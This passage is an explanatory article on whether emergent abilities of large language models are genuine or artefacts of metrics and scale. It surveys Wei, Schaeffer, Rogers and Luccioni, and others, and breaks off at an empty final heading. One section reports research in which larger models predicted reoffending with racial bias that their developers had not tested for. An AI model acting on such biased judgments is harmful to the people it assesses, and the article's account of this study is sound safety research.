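# Emergent abilities in large language models: new capabilities or interpolation of training data?

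## The two questions and the meanings of "emergent"

Emergent abilities of large language models are skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, that researchers have reported as absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, or as appearing although nobody trained the model for them. The term caught on in 2022, and researchers have argued since about whether such abilities exist. Part of the argument is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "emergent" to mean different things and tend to treat two separate questions as one.

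### Training and testing a language model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A chatbot produces all its text by picking one token from this distribution, adding it to the end and repeating the process.

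Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives running text, much of it from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, most of them called weights) so that the real token becomes more probable next time. Nobody types in facts or rules, but predicting well takes knowledge. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model must either do a little arithmetic or have seen that sentence before, and much of the difficulty in judging emergent abilities comes from distinguishing the two.

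The loss measures how badly the guessing goes. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.44 has a loss of about 0.82 on that token. At a probability of 0.88 the loss would be about 0.13, and at 1 it would be zero.

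Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. As scale grows, loss falls along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, that researchers can extrapolate. Under one such law, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens for a given amount of computation $C$ both grow roughly as $\sqrt{C}$, so a developer with four times the computation should double both. Larger models are therefore usually trained on more text as well.

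A pretrained model continues text and does not necessarily follow instructions. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses.

Most people care less about a model's loss than about what the model can do. Researchers measure this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The choice of metric matters because some metrics give partial credit and others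 don't. If the question is 457 plus 3, an all-or-nothing metric gives both 461 and 902 a zero, whereas a metric that compares digits gives 461 some credit. The test questions also should not appear in the model's training data, which is hard to guarantee when that data includes trillions of tokens of web text.

Most early reports of emergent abilities tested models with few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) popularized the method with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. To test translation, the experimenter writes a prompt with some English phrases, each followed by its French translation, then a final English phrase without one. The most probable continuation should be the missing translation. Brown and colleagues typically gave between 10 and 100 such demonstrations; "one-shot" means a single demonstration and "zero-shot" an instruction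 alone. Learning from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model picks up is lost when the conversation ends.

Brown and colleagues leave open, in a footnote, whether the model learns the task from scratch or recognises a pattern that it saw in training. There is some evidence for recognition. Jurafsky and Martin point out that demonstrations with wrong answers can still raise a model's score, so their main use seems to be to show which task the experimenter wants and in what format.

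### Abrupt, or new?

One question is whether an ability appears abruptly as models grow, so that nobody could have predicted it from smaller ones. This question is about how performance changes with model size. The other question is whether the ability goes beyond what the training data taught, and we can ask that about a single model.

The two meanings often appear together. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper that popularized the term, defends the concept in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He writes that emergent abilities are interesting partly because they are hard to predict from smaller models and because the trainer never explicitly specified them. Both claims may be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, as a hypothetical example shows.

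Whether scores jump or rise steadily with model size doesn't establish whether an ability is new. Suppose that an island has its own calendar, and that a benchmark asks models to convert ordinary dates into island dates. An answer counts only if day, month and year are all correct. In one case, the training text includes an island almanac with thousands of worked conversions, many of them one day away from the dates in the test. Four models of increasing size score 0%, 1%, 2% and 75%, because only the largest had the capacity to retain the almanac. In another case, the training text never mentions the island, and the prompt explains the calendar's rules. The four models score 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, even though no document taught any of them to make these conversions.

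A sceptic could object that the models in the second case may only have interpolated, or blended what they had read, since the training text surely described other calendars and contained a great deal of arithmetic. That may be true. Whether the ability then counts as new depends on how close training data must be to a task before we say the model learned the task from it, and plotting scores against model size cannot settle that question.

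### Senses of "emergent" in research on language models

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, sorted out the terminology. Anna Rogers is a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, and Sasha Luccioni was then at the AI company Hugging Face. They found at least four uses of "emergent" in the literature:

- A property that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for that property (the untrained sense). Bommasani and colleagues (2021) wrote in this sense that GPT-3's few-shot performance was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".
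- A property that the model learned from its pretraining data (the learned sense), which is more or less the opposite.
- A property absent from smaller models and present in larger ones (the scale sense). This is the definition that Wei and colleagues gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).
- A property that appears sharply, and at a scale nobody could foresee (the sharp sense). Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) described emergence this way in order to dispute it.

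The learned sense need not detain anyone. It describes what happens whenever training succeeds, and Rogers and Luccioni suggest calling such properties "learned".

The scale sense and the sharp sense are easy to confuse, partly because Wei and colleagues used both without clearly separating them. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that their one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper makes clear that they meant both. Taken literally, the definition would cover a skill that improves gradually from hopeless to excellent. Most later writers include suddenness in their definitions. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" past a threshold of size or computation, and then reports the dispute about whether the suddenness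 is real.

Rogers and Luccioni object that the scale sense may reduce to the learned sense. If a small and a large model both trained on text resembling the test, the large one should do better simply because it can absorb more of that text. The models often differ in their training data too. BERT, a Google model from 2018, trained on roughly 3.3 billion tokens, while PaLM, from 2022, trained on 780 billion. A skill that PaLM has and BERT lacks could come from the bigger network or from the extra text. Rogers and Luccioni also object to the sharp sense, both because of the problem of metrics and because researchers have too few model sizes to compare. If the models tested have 13, 70 and 150 billion parameters, performance could rise gradually at the sizes in between without anyone measuring it.

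The remaining sense, an ability the model was not explicitly trained for, is ambiguous. In pretraining, models are explicitly trained only to predict tokens, so on a broad interpretation every other skill is emergent. Rogers and Luccioni therefore distinguish two versions of this sense. In the first, a property is emergent if the model had no exposure to training data for it. In the second, it is emergent even if the model had such data, as long as the developers did not know the data was there.

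Under the definition that refers to unaware developers, emergence depends on what the developers know. ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible (and often illegal) chess moves may have surprised people, but the web is full of chess transcripts. Rogers and Luccioni remark that if this counts as emergence, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

The substantive reading of "emergent" is that the model had no relevant training data, and Rogers's case against emergent abilities depends on it. This reading is harder to apply than it looks. In the lecture slides *Facts on LLMs*, Rogers (2025) asks what would have to be missing from GPT-3's training data for its English-to-French translation to count as emergent. The answer could be parallel texts in the two languages, bilingual word lists, or all French text. Each makes the claim of emergence more demanding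 than the last, and the phrase "training data for that property" could mean any of the three.

The same slides report a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in language processing. Most of them took "emergence" to mean roughly generalisation, or success on cases that were not in the training data, and most did not believe that language models have emergent properties. The respondents' usual meaning differs from the definition that researchers cite most, that of Wei and colleagues, which is about model size.

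### Emergence in philosophy and complexity science

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, George Henry Lewes first used the word "emergent" for a philosophical position in 1875. On the encyclopedia's account, something emergent depends on its parts but is also partly autonomous from them. Its leading example is a tornado, which consists of dust and debris and depends on them, but not on any particular speck. A meteorologist can also understand tornadoes without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers distinguish a weak form of emergence, compatible with the view that fundamental physics determines everything, from a strong form, in which the whole has fundamentally new causal powers. Only the weak form matters here; CSET rules out the strong form for neural networks.

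The slogan for this idea, "More Is Different", is the title of a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", a passage quoted by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues cited Anderson when they described emergence as quantitative change that leads to qualitative change, and their paper spread the term widely. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, puts the number of citations of their paper at more than 5,500. But the term lost part of its original meaning when it was borrowed. In the original sense, a tornado is emergent because one can describe it without describing its particles, regardless of how suddenly it forms.

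Rogers and Luccioni think language models have emergent properties in this older sense, since nobody can yet explain what a model encodes by reading its weights. They add that the same is true of a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so large models are not special in this respect. Because this sense of the word applies to nearly every neural network, we can't use it to settle a dispute about particular abilities.

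Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, define emergence more strictly. They come from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, and their main example is a fluid. One could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts its behaviour from a few bulk quantities such as pressure. They argue that emergence requires at least a simpler, coarse-grained description that predicts a system's behaviour without the underlying details. To call a language model's ability emergent, researchers must therefore find a compact mechanism inside the network that accounts for it. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, of which at least some should hold: a new organisation that arises with scale, a rapid transition like a change of phase, compressed internal representations that the model uses,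 a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalisation from one task to others.

An abrupt rise in a benchmark score does not establish any of this. They note that a computer program that works only once its last piece is in place also goes from useless to useful in one step, and nobody calls that emergence. In physics, complex structure comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out". They are also wary of attributing emergence to language models because these are "knowledge-in" systems, which extract their structure from an enormously rich body of text, and emergence has less to explain when more of the structure is already in the text.

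The closest Krakauer and colleagues come to a positive example is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because a later study described the representation as a large bag of heuristics and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. The example also shows that their standard does not answer either of the two earlier questions, since it involved no increase in scale and the network was trained to predict legal moves. A compact mechanism would still be relevant to novelty, because it could help a model handle cases unlike any it had seen. Berti and colleagues adopt the standard in their survey but concede that most of the 137 abilities Wei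 and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. Intelligence in their sense means doing more with less, by reusing a few compact ideas across many problems. A pocket calculator is very capable, but engineers built in its functions, and it cannot turn one method into another by analogy. A physicist who understands the inverse square law for gravity can also apply it to electrostatics and sound. Writing in September 2025, they judged that language models showed emergent capability at best. Because their criterion is how much a system can do with a few ideas, neither high scores nor solving a problem that had defeated everyone else could overturn that judgment unless researchers also knew how the model did it.

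One of their supporting arguments looks weaker than the rest. They say that people can reorganise how they approach a task within minutes of hearing a sentence of explanation, while a monkey needs long trial and error, and that nobody has demonstrated a similar ability in a language model. But a model that changes what it does after reading an instruction, with no change to its weights, seems at least a candidate. Whether it counts depends on whether the model learned something from the instruction or only recalled what it had learned in pretraining, a question Brown and colleagues left open in their footnote.

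## The case that scale brings new abilities

Between 2020 and 2022, developers trained much larger versions of the same kind of network on the same task, predicting the next token. The larger versions did things the smaller ones could not do at all. Researchers who believe that scale brings new abilities add that nobody had trained the models to do these things or could have foreseen them by studying the smaller models. Most of the dispute still refers to the models from those years, although later ones have long since surpassed them.

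### What GPT-3 could do

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 80.2% of three-digit addition problems, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10%.

To check whether the model had memorised the sums, the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall. This is decent evidence that the model had not memorised the answers, but it may still have learned the method from worked sums with other numbers.

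For a stricter test, Brown and colleagues invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear in anyone's writing. In one, the model had to recover "succession" from a string with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters. The largest model solved about 8% of these puzzles from an instruction alone and about 67% after seeing 100 examples. The puzzle is harder for a language model than it looks because the model processes text as tokens that average 0.7 of a word, so solving it requires information about how the tokens are spelled. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seemed to learn these tasks from the prompt, though they could not confirm that the tasks were absent from the training data. No model could reverse the letters of a word.

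Scores on these puzzles generally rose smoothly with model size, as they did on most of GPT-3's benchmarks. So the tasks most likely to be new to the model did not show the sharpest jumps.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, used these results to make a claim about emergence, by which they meant behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In their history of the field, the method for a task emerged from examples in early machine learning, the useful features of the input also emerged in deep learning, and in-context learning itself emerged with GPT-3. They said nobody had anticipated this last step, which is a little strong, because GPT-2 had already shown weak in-context learning. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test their hunch that this ability would improve with scale, though they couldn't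 predict from this hunch which tasks the largest model would manage.

### Scores against training computation

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They applied their size-based definition to few-shot tasks by checking whether models scored at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

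"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots each model as a point, with its score on the vertical axis and its training computation on the horizontal one. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and training the largest GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ of them. Plots against the number of parameters have much the same shape, because developers had increased parameters and computation together.

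Wei and colleagues did not plot scores against the amount of training text because many model families used the same amount for every size. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens and all three PaLM models on 780 billion, so extra text cannot explain a jump within either family. It could explain one in LaMDA, whose 137-billion-parameter version trained on 674 billion tokens while the 29-billion version trained on 132 billion. Rogers and Luccioni also object that a bigger network may retain more of the same text.

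Some of the thresholds come from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that researchers contributed to a project at Google. One task, modified arithmetic, tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 rose above chance on it at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA did so at 68 billion.

| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
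| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Modified arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Unscrambling a word | LaMDA | 137 billion | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context (which sense a word has) | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

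These thresholds are less exact than they look. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which supposedly acquired three-digit addition, got fewer than one problem in ten right. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, describes the curve as flat up to that size. If so, the jump falls between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where OpenAI had no model. The gap in the Gopher family runs from 7 to 280 billion, so Rogers and Luccioni's objection about untested sizes applies to both families.

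The Word in Context benchmark probably provides the best evidence that scale brings new abilities. The largest GPT-3 scored at chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which reads in one direction, as GPT-3 does. PaLM failed the test with 62 billion parameters but passed with 540 billion. Wei and colleagues inferred that any task on which every current model fails is a candidate for future emergence, and they listed dozens of such tasks.

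### Methods that helped only large models

Wei and colleagues extended the idea of emergence to methods of using a model. They call a method emergent if it has no effect or hurts performance until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, gave no advantage on mathematical word problems for models trained with less than about $10^{23}$ FLOPs. Wei and Tay report that at about $10^{24}$ FLOPs, it raised the score on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, to 57%. They point out that nobody had explicitly trained the models to reason this way.

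Similarly, in one set of experiments, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. In another method, a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true. This predicted the model's mistakes better than standard methods only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

The scale at which a new ability appears can be quite small. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write down intermediate results while adding eight-digit numbers, the technique began to help at 40 million parameters, a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3.

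### How many abilities jump?

Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that BIG-Bench's organisers looked for sudden improvements and found "breakthroughs", rapid and dramatic jumps at some threshold scale, on about 5% of the tasks. One task was to name a film from a string of emojis. The simplest models produced gibberish, those of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When the organisers offered multiple-choice answers instead, the improvement was more gradual.

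Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, with every model near chance. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, in some cases because the scores were too noisy. They therefore classed a third of the tasks as emergent, while the benchmark's organisers classed a twentieth that way. Some of the difference comes from PaLM, since 42 of the 67 emergent tasks first rose above chance with a PaLM model.

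The rest probably comes from the criterion. Two of the authors judged each curve by eye, and the paper concedes that "near-random" is a subjective standard. The two classifications also disagree on individual tasks. Berti and colleagues report that the task of identifying chemical elements scored high on BIG-Bench's index of "breakthroughness", but Wei and colleagues put it among the smoothly improving tasks.

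The figure of 137 emergent abilities comes from Wei's later blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 topics from MMLU, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 methods such as chain of thought. The total overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the 51 topics are all parts of one benchmark. Of those topics, 44 are on the list because the Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters passed them and the one with 7 billion did not. Wei concluded from the list that further scaling would unlock more abilities.

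### Explanations, and their limits

Wei and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for the jumps, and the ones they offered are tentative. One is that a network has a fixed number of layers, and a problem that takes $l$ steps, each depending on the one before, may need a number of layers that grows with $l$, so a smaller model may be too shallow. This could explain jumps in arithmetic and logic puzzles. But they found no clear trend in which categories of BIG-Bench tasks jump. Mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, while emotional understanding and telling apart the senses of a word were near the top.

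Another suggested explanation was that larger models have enough parameters to store the facts needed to answer questions without looking anything up. This is plausible for much of MMLU. On this account, though, those abilities are poor examples of novelty, because the larger model succeeds by retaining more of its training data.

They also considered whether the scoring hides gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers as well as its score. The loss fell even across the sizes at which the score stayed near chance, so the small models were improving in a way the score did not show. On the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at smaller scales and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

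Wei and colleagues thought the choice of metric was at best part of the explanation for sudden jumps in scores. Several tasks still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, and the researchers could not use the loss curves to explain why scores rose when they did or to predict when they would. Critics have since made scoring their main objection. Wei replies that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Others attribute most of the few-shot results to in-context learning.

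### Why unpredictable abilities worried safety researchers

A few months before that survey, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) had described the same pattern as a safety problem. The paper started from the observation that a model's overall loss falls predictably with scale, while its performance on a particular task may change unpredictably. Both can happen because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves. Smaller versions of Gopher, for example, scored under 30% on MMLU, while the version with 280 billion parameters reached 60%.

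Scaling laws let developers predict the loss a model will reach with a given training budget. Lower loss tends to make a model more useful, so a large training run is a fairly safe investment. Developers therefore have an incentive to train large models even though they don't know which specific abilities those models will have. Some of these abilities may be harmful, and safety tests on smaller models will miss any that only the large model has.

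An ability can go unnoticed after training until someone tries the right prompt. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues picked a task that they thought no one should give to a language model. They gave models short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. Accuracy rose with size to 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm that journalists had criticised as inaccurate and racially biased. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.21 times as often as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

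The racial disparity grew smoothly with model size from about 12 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show a sudden jump. It supports the more modest claim that a model can have a harmful ability its developers neither intended nor thought to test for. That claim would hold even if every abrupt curve were an artifact of the scoring.

### Smaller models that could do the same tasks

The 2022 survey itself contains some of the strongest evidence against tying abilities to size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks, including the emoji films, logic grid puzzles and understanding metaphors, on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance but the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did not. That PaLM had about a third of GPT-3's parameters and used slightly less training computation. They also list three tasks, including debugging code, on which the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion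 parameters, rose above chance after all earlier models had scored near it. This model used about an eighth of GPT-3's training computation.

Training methods also began to work on smaller models. Soon after a study found that instruction tuning needed a very large model, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, and human raters preferred its responses to those of much larger models.

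Later work also supports this view, although it does not retest the 137 abilities individually. Du and colleagues (2024), as described by Berti and colleagues, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then climbed. Models with the same loss tended to score similarly regardless of size. Wei and colleagues had put GPT-3's threshold on MMLU at 175 billion parameters.

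If an 8-billion-parameter model can do something that a 175-billion-parameter model cannot, the ability does not literally fit the definition "absent in smaller models and present in larger ones". That definition works only within a family of models that share an architecture and training data, and even then an ability can be emergent in one family but not in another. Wei and colleagues accepted much of this, writing that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better data or training might lower it. They suggested treating emergence as a function of several related variables, including loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. But loss cannot fully replace size, because Berti and colleagues cite two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on downstream tasks.

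The exceptions also weaken the idea that scale itself produces the ability. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM may have done better for its size because its training data was of higher quality, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or because it split numbers into separate digits. Nobody tested these differences one at a time because doing so would have been too expensive. Wei and colleagues concluded that a model needed both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters to answer questions in Persian.

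## The case that the jumps come from measurement

Wei and colleagues had considered whether their scoring could produce the jumps and concluded that it was at best part of the explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed emergence in the sharp sense in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that scoring explains nearly all of the jumps. On their account, models improve gradually as they grow, and the jumps appear because researchers use metrics that give no credit unless an answer is entirely right.

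### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power of its number of parameters $N$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, the probability $p$ of producing the right token is

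$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the right answer is $L$ tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is. If the model's chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on whether it got the others right, then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^L$$

A more lenient metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Ignoring insertions and deletions, its expected value is about $L(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

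| Probability of getting a token right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Between 0.5 and 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls by a factor of five while the exact-match score rises nearly twentyfold.

Suppose each model in a family is ten times the size of the last and has half its loss per token, starting from a loss of 1.6. On five-token answers, the first five models would score about 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61% by exact match. On a chart, the first two would look like complete failures, and a reader might conclude that the ability appeared with the third. Measured by edit distance, the same models would make about 4.0, 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5 errors per answer, which would look like gradual improvement rather than emergence.

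Even the exact-match curve in this example is smooth, so the choice of metric does not fully explain a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues add two causes. Researchers test too few large models to trace the rise, and their tests have too few questions to detect low accuracy. A test of 100 questions cannot give a score between 0% and 1%. The smallest model in the example would answer about one question in 3,000 correctly, so it would score zero on such a test about 97% of the time. Researchers would then record that it lacked the ability, although it had a little of it.

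The assumption that errors are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that forgets to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once. They defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves, and they could check its predictions.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic, the best-known example of a jump. In March 2023 OpenAI offered public access to four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two worked examples and then asked it either to multiply two two-digit numbers or to add two four-digit numbers. When they scored the outputs by exact match, they saw the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, they saw steady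 improvement instead. The comparison is persuasive because only the scoring changed.

They also generated more test questions to measure low scores more finely. Every model did better than chance, even by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

Arithmetic suits the theory unusually well, since its answers have several tokens and each token has one correct value. Rogers and Luccioni's objection about untested sizes also applies to Schaeffer and colleagues, because four model sizes are too few to establish that a rise is smooth. They had no more information about the shape of the curve between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters than the researchers they criticised.

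### Which metrics produce the jumps

If jumps come from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. If they come from scoring, they should cluster under a few harsh metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics between them. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score devised by the benchmark's organisers. Leaving aside its sign, which shows whether performance rose or fell, the score is

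$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

where $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th model in order of size. The score is high when the total change is much bigger than the typical change from one model to the next, as it is when one step accounts for most of the improvement.

At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. On Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent tasks, 4 metrics did, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that such metrics are "very harsh judges".

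The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The figure also includes jumps on multiple-choice tasks, and $p^L$ cannot explain all of these because many require only a single choice, not a long string of correct tokens. For those tasks, the argument relies on the metric being discontinuous. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26%, its answer can change from wrong to right.

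Schaeffer and colleagues tested that part of the argument on tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric. When they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model assigns to each option and that option's true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better, and small changes in probability make small changes in the score.

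Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) dispute that reading of the result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, because a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated but no better at answering the questions, so only scores below 0.75 show any ability at the task.

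Du and colleagues then compared the published LaMDA curves with the scores that guessing would produce. They inferred from the size of the plotted scores that these had been divided by the number of options. If so, guessing on the four tasks, which had two, two, four and five options, gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest model beat those values. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models getting better at guessing evenly, and the ability would still appear only in the largest model. This is a serious objection to the LaMDA result, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

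### Producing jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of test pictures reconstructed with an error below a fixed cut-off. On this metric, the ability to reconstruct images appeared abruptly.

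They did much the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size, but performance appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, even in a small network that does nothing remarkable, but they can't show that metrics produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper implies that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also warn that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, so anyone who looks through all the combinations will probably find some jumps by chance.

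### Whether a nearly right answer should count

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. If someone asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23, they want 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Researchers also tend to improve whatever their benchmarks measure, which is another reason to measure the result people want.

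Rogers and Luccioni reply that if the metric creates the jump, it is unclear what we can learn from it about language models in particular, since a shallow autoencoder can be made to show one too. Both points seem right. A program that must get fifty steps correct goes from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of $p$, and that matters to anyone who uses it or fears it. But if $p$ rises smoothly, anyone who has measured it can calculate roughly when the change will come. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether exact success is important than about whether anyone can predict it.

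Wei had a stronger case on prediction in 2023. He wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if researchers could use it on small models to forecast larger models' exact-match scores. But he had seen no substantial evidence of this, and his own team's loss curves had not provided any. Even the loss had a large kink on a task involving the phonetic alphabet.

In reply to the complaint about too few model sizes, Wei grants that with enough intermediate sizes the curve would probably look continuous, since adding one parameter to a million is unlikely to take a model from 50% to 90%. But he argues that performance would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. By contrast, he says, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while some abilities can't be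 predicted even from models trained with half as much. Rogers and Luccioni consider the comparison unfair, because OpenAI knew in advance what it wanted to predict and designed its training to be predictable, while nobody had planned the model families tested on BIG-Bench around its tasks.

Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. They note that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics and give the example of cliques, groups of points in a network that are all connected to one another. As one adds connections at random, a clique of a given size goes from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present within a narrow range of the number of connections, and this transition is not created by the choice of metric.

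### A threshold that remains under continuous metrics

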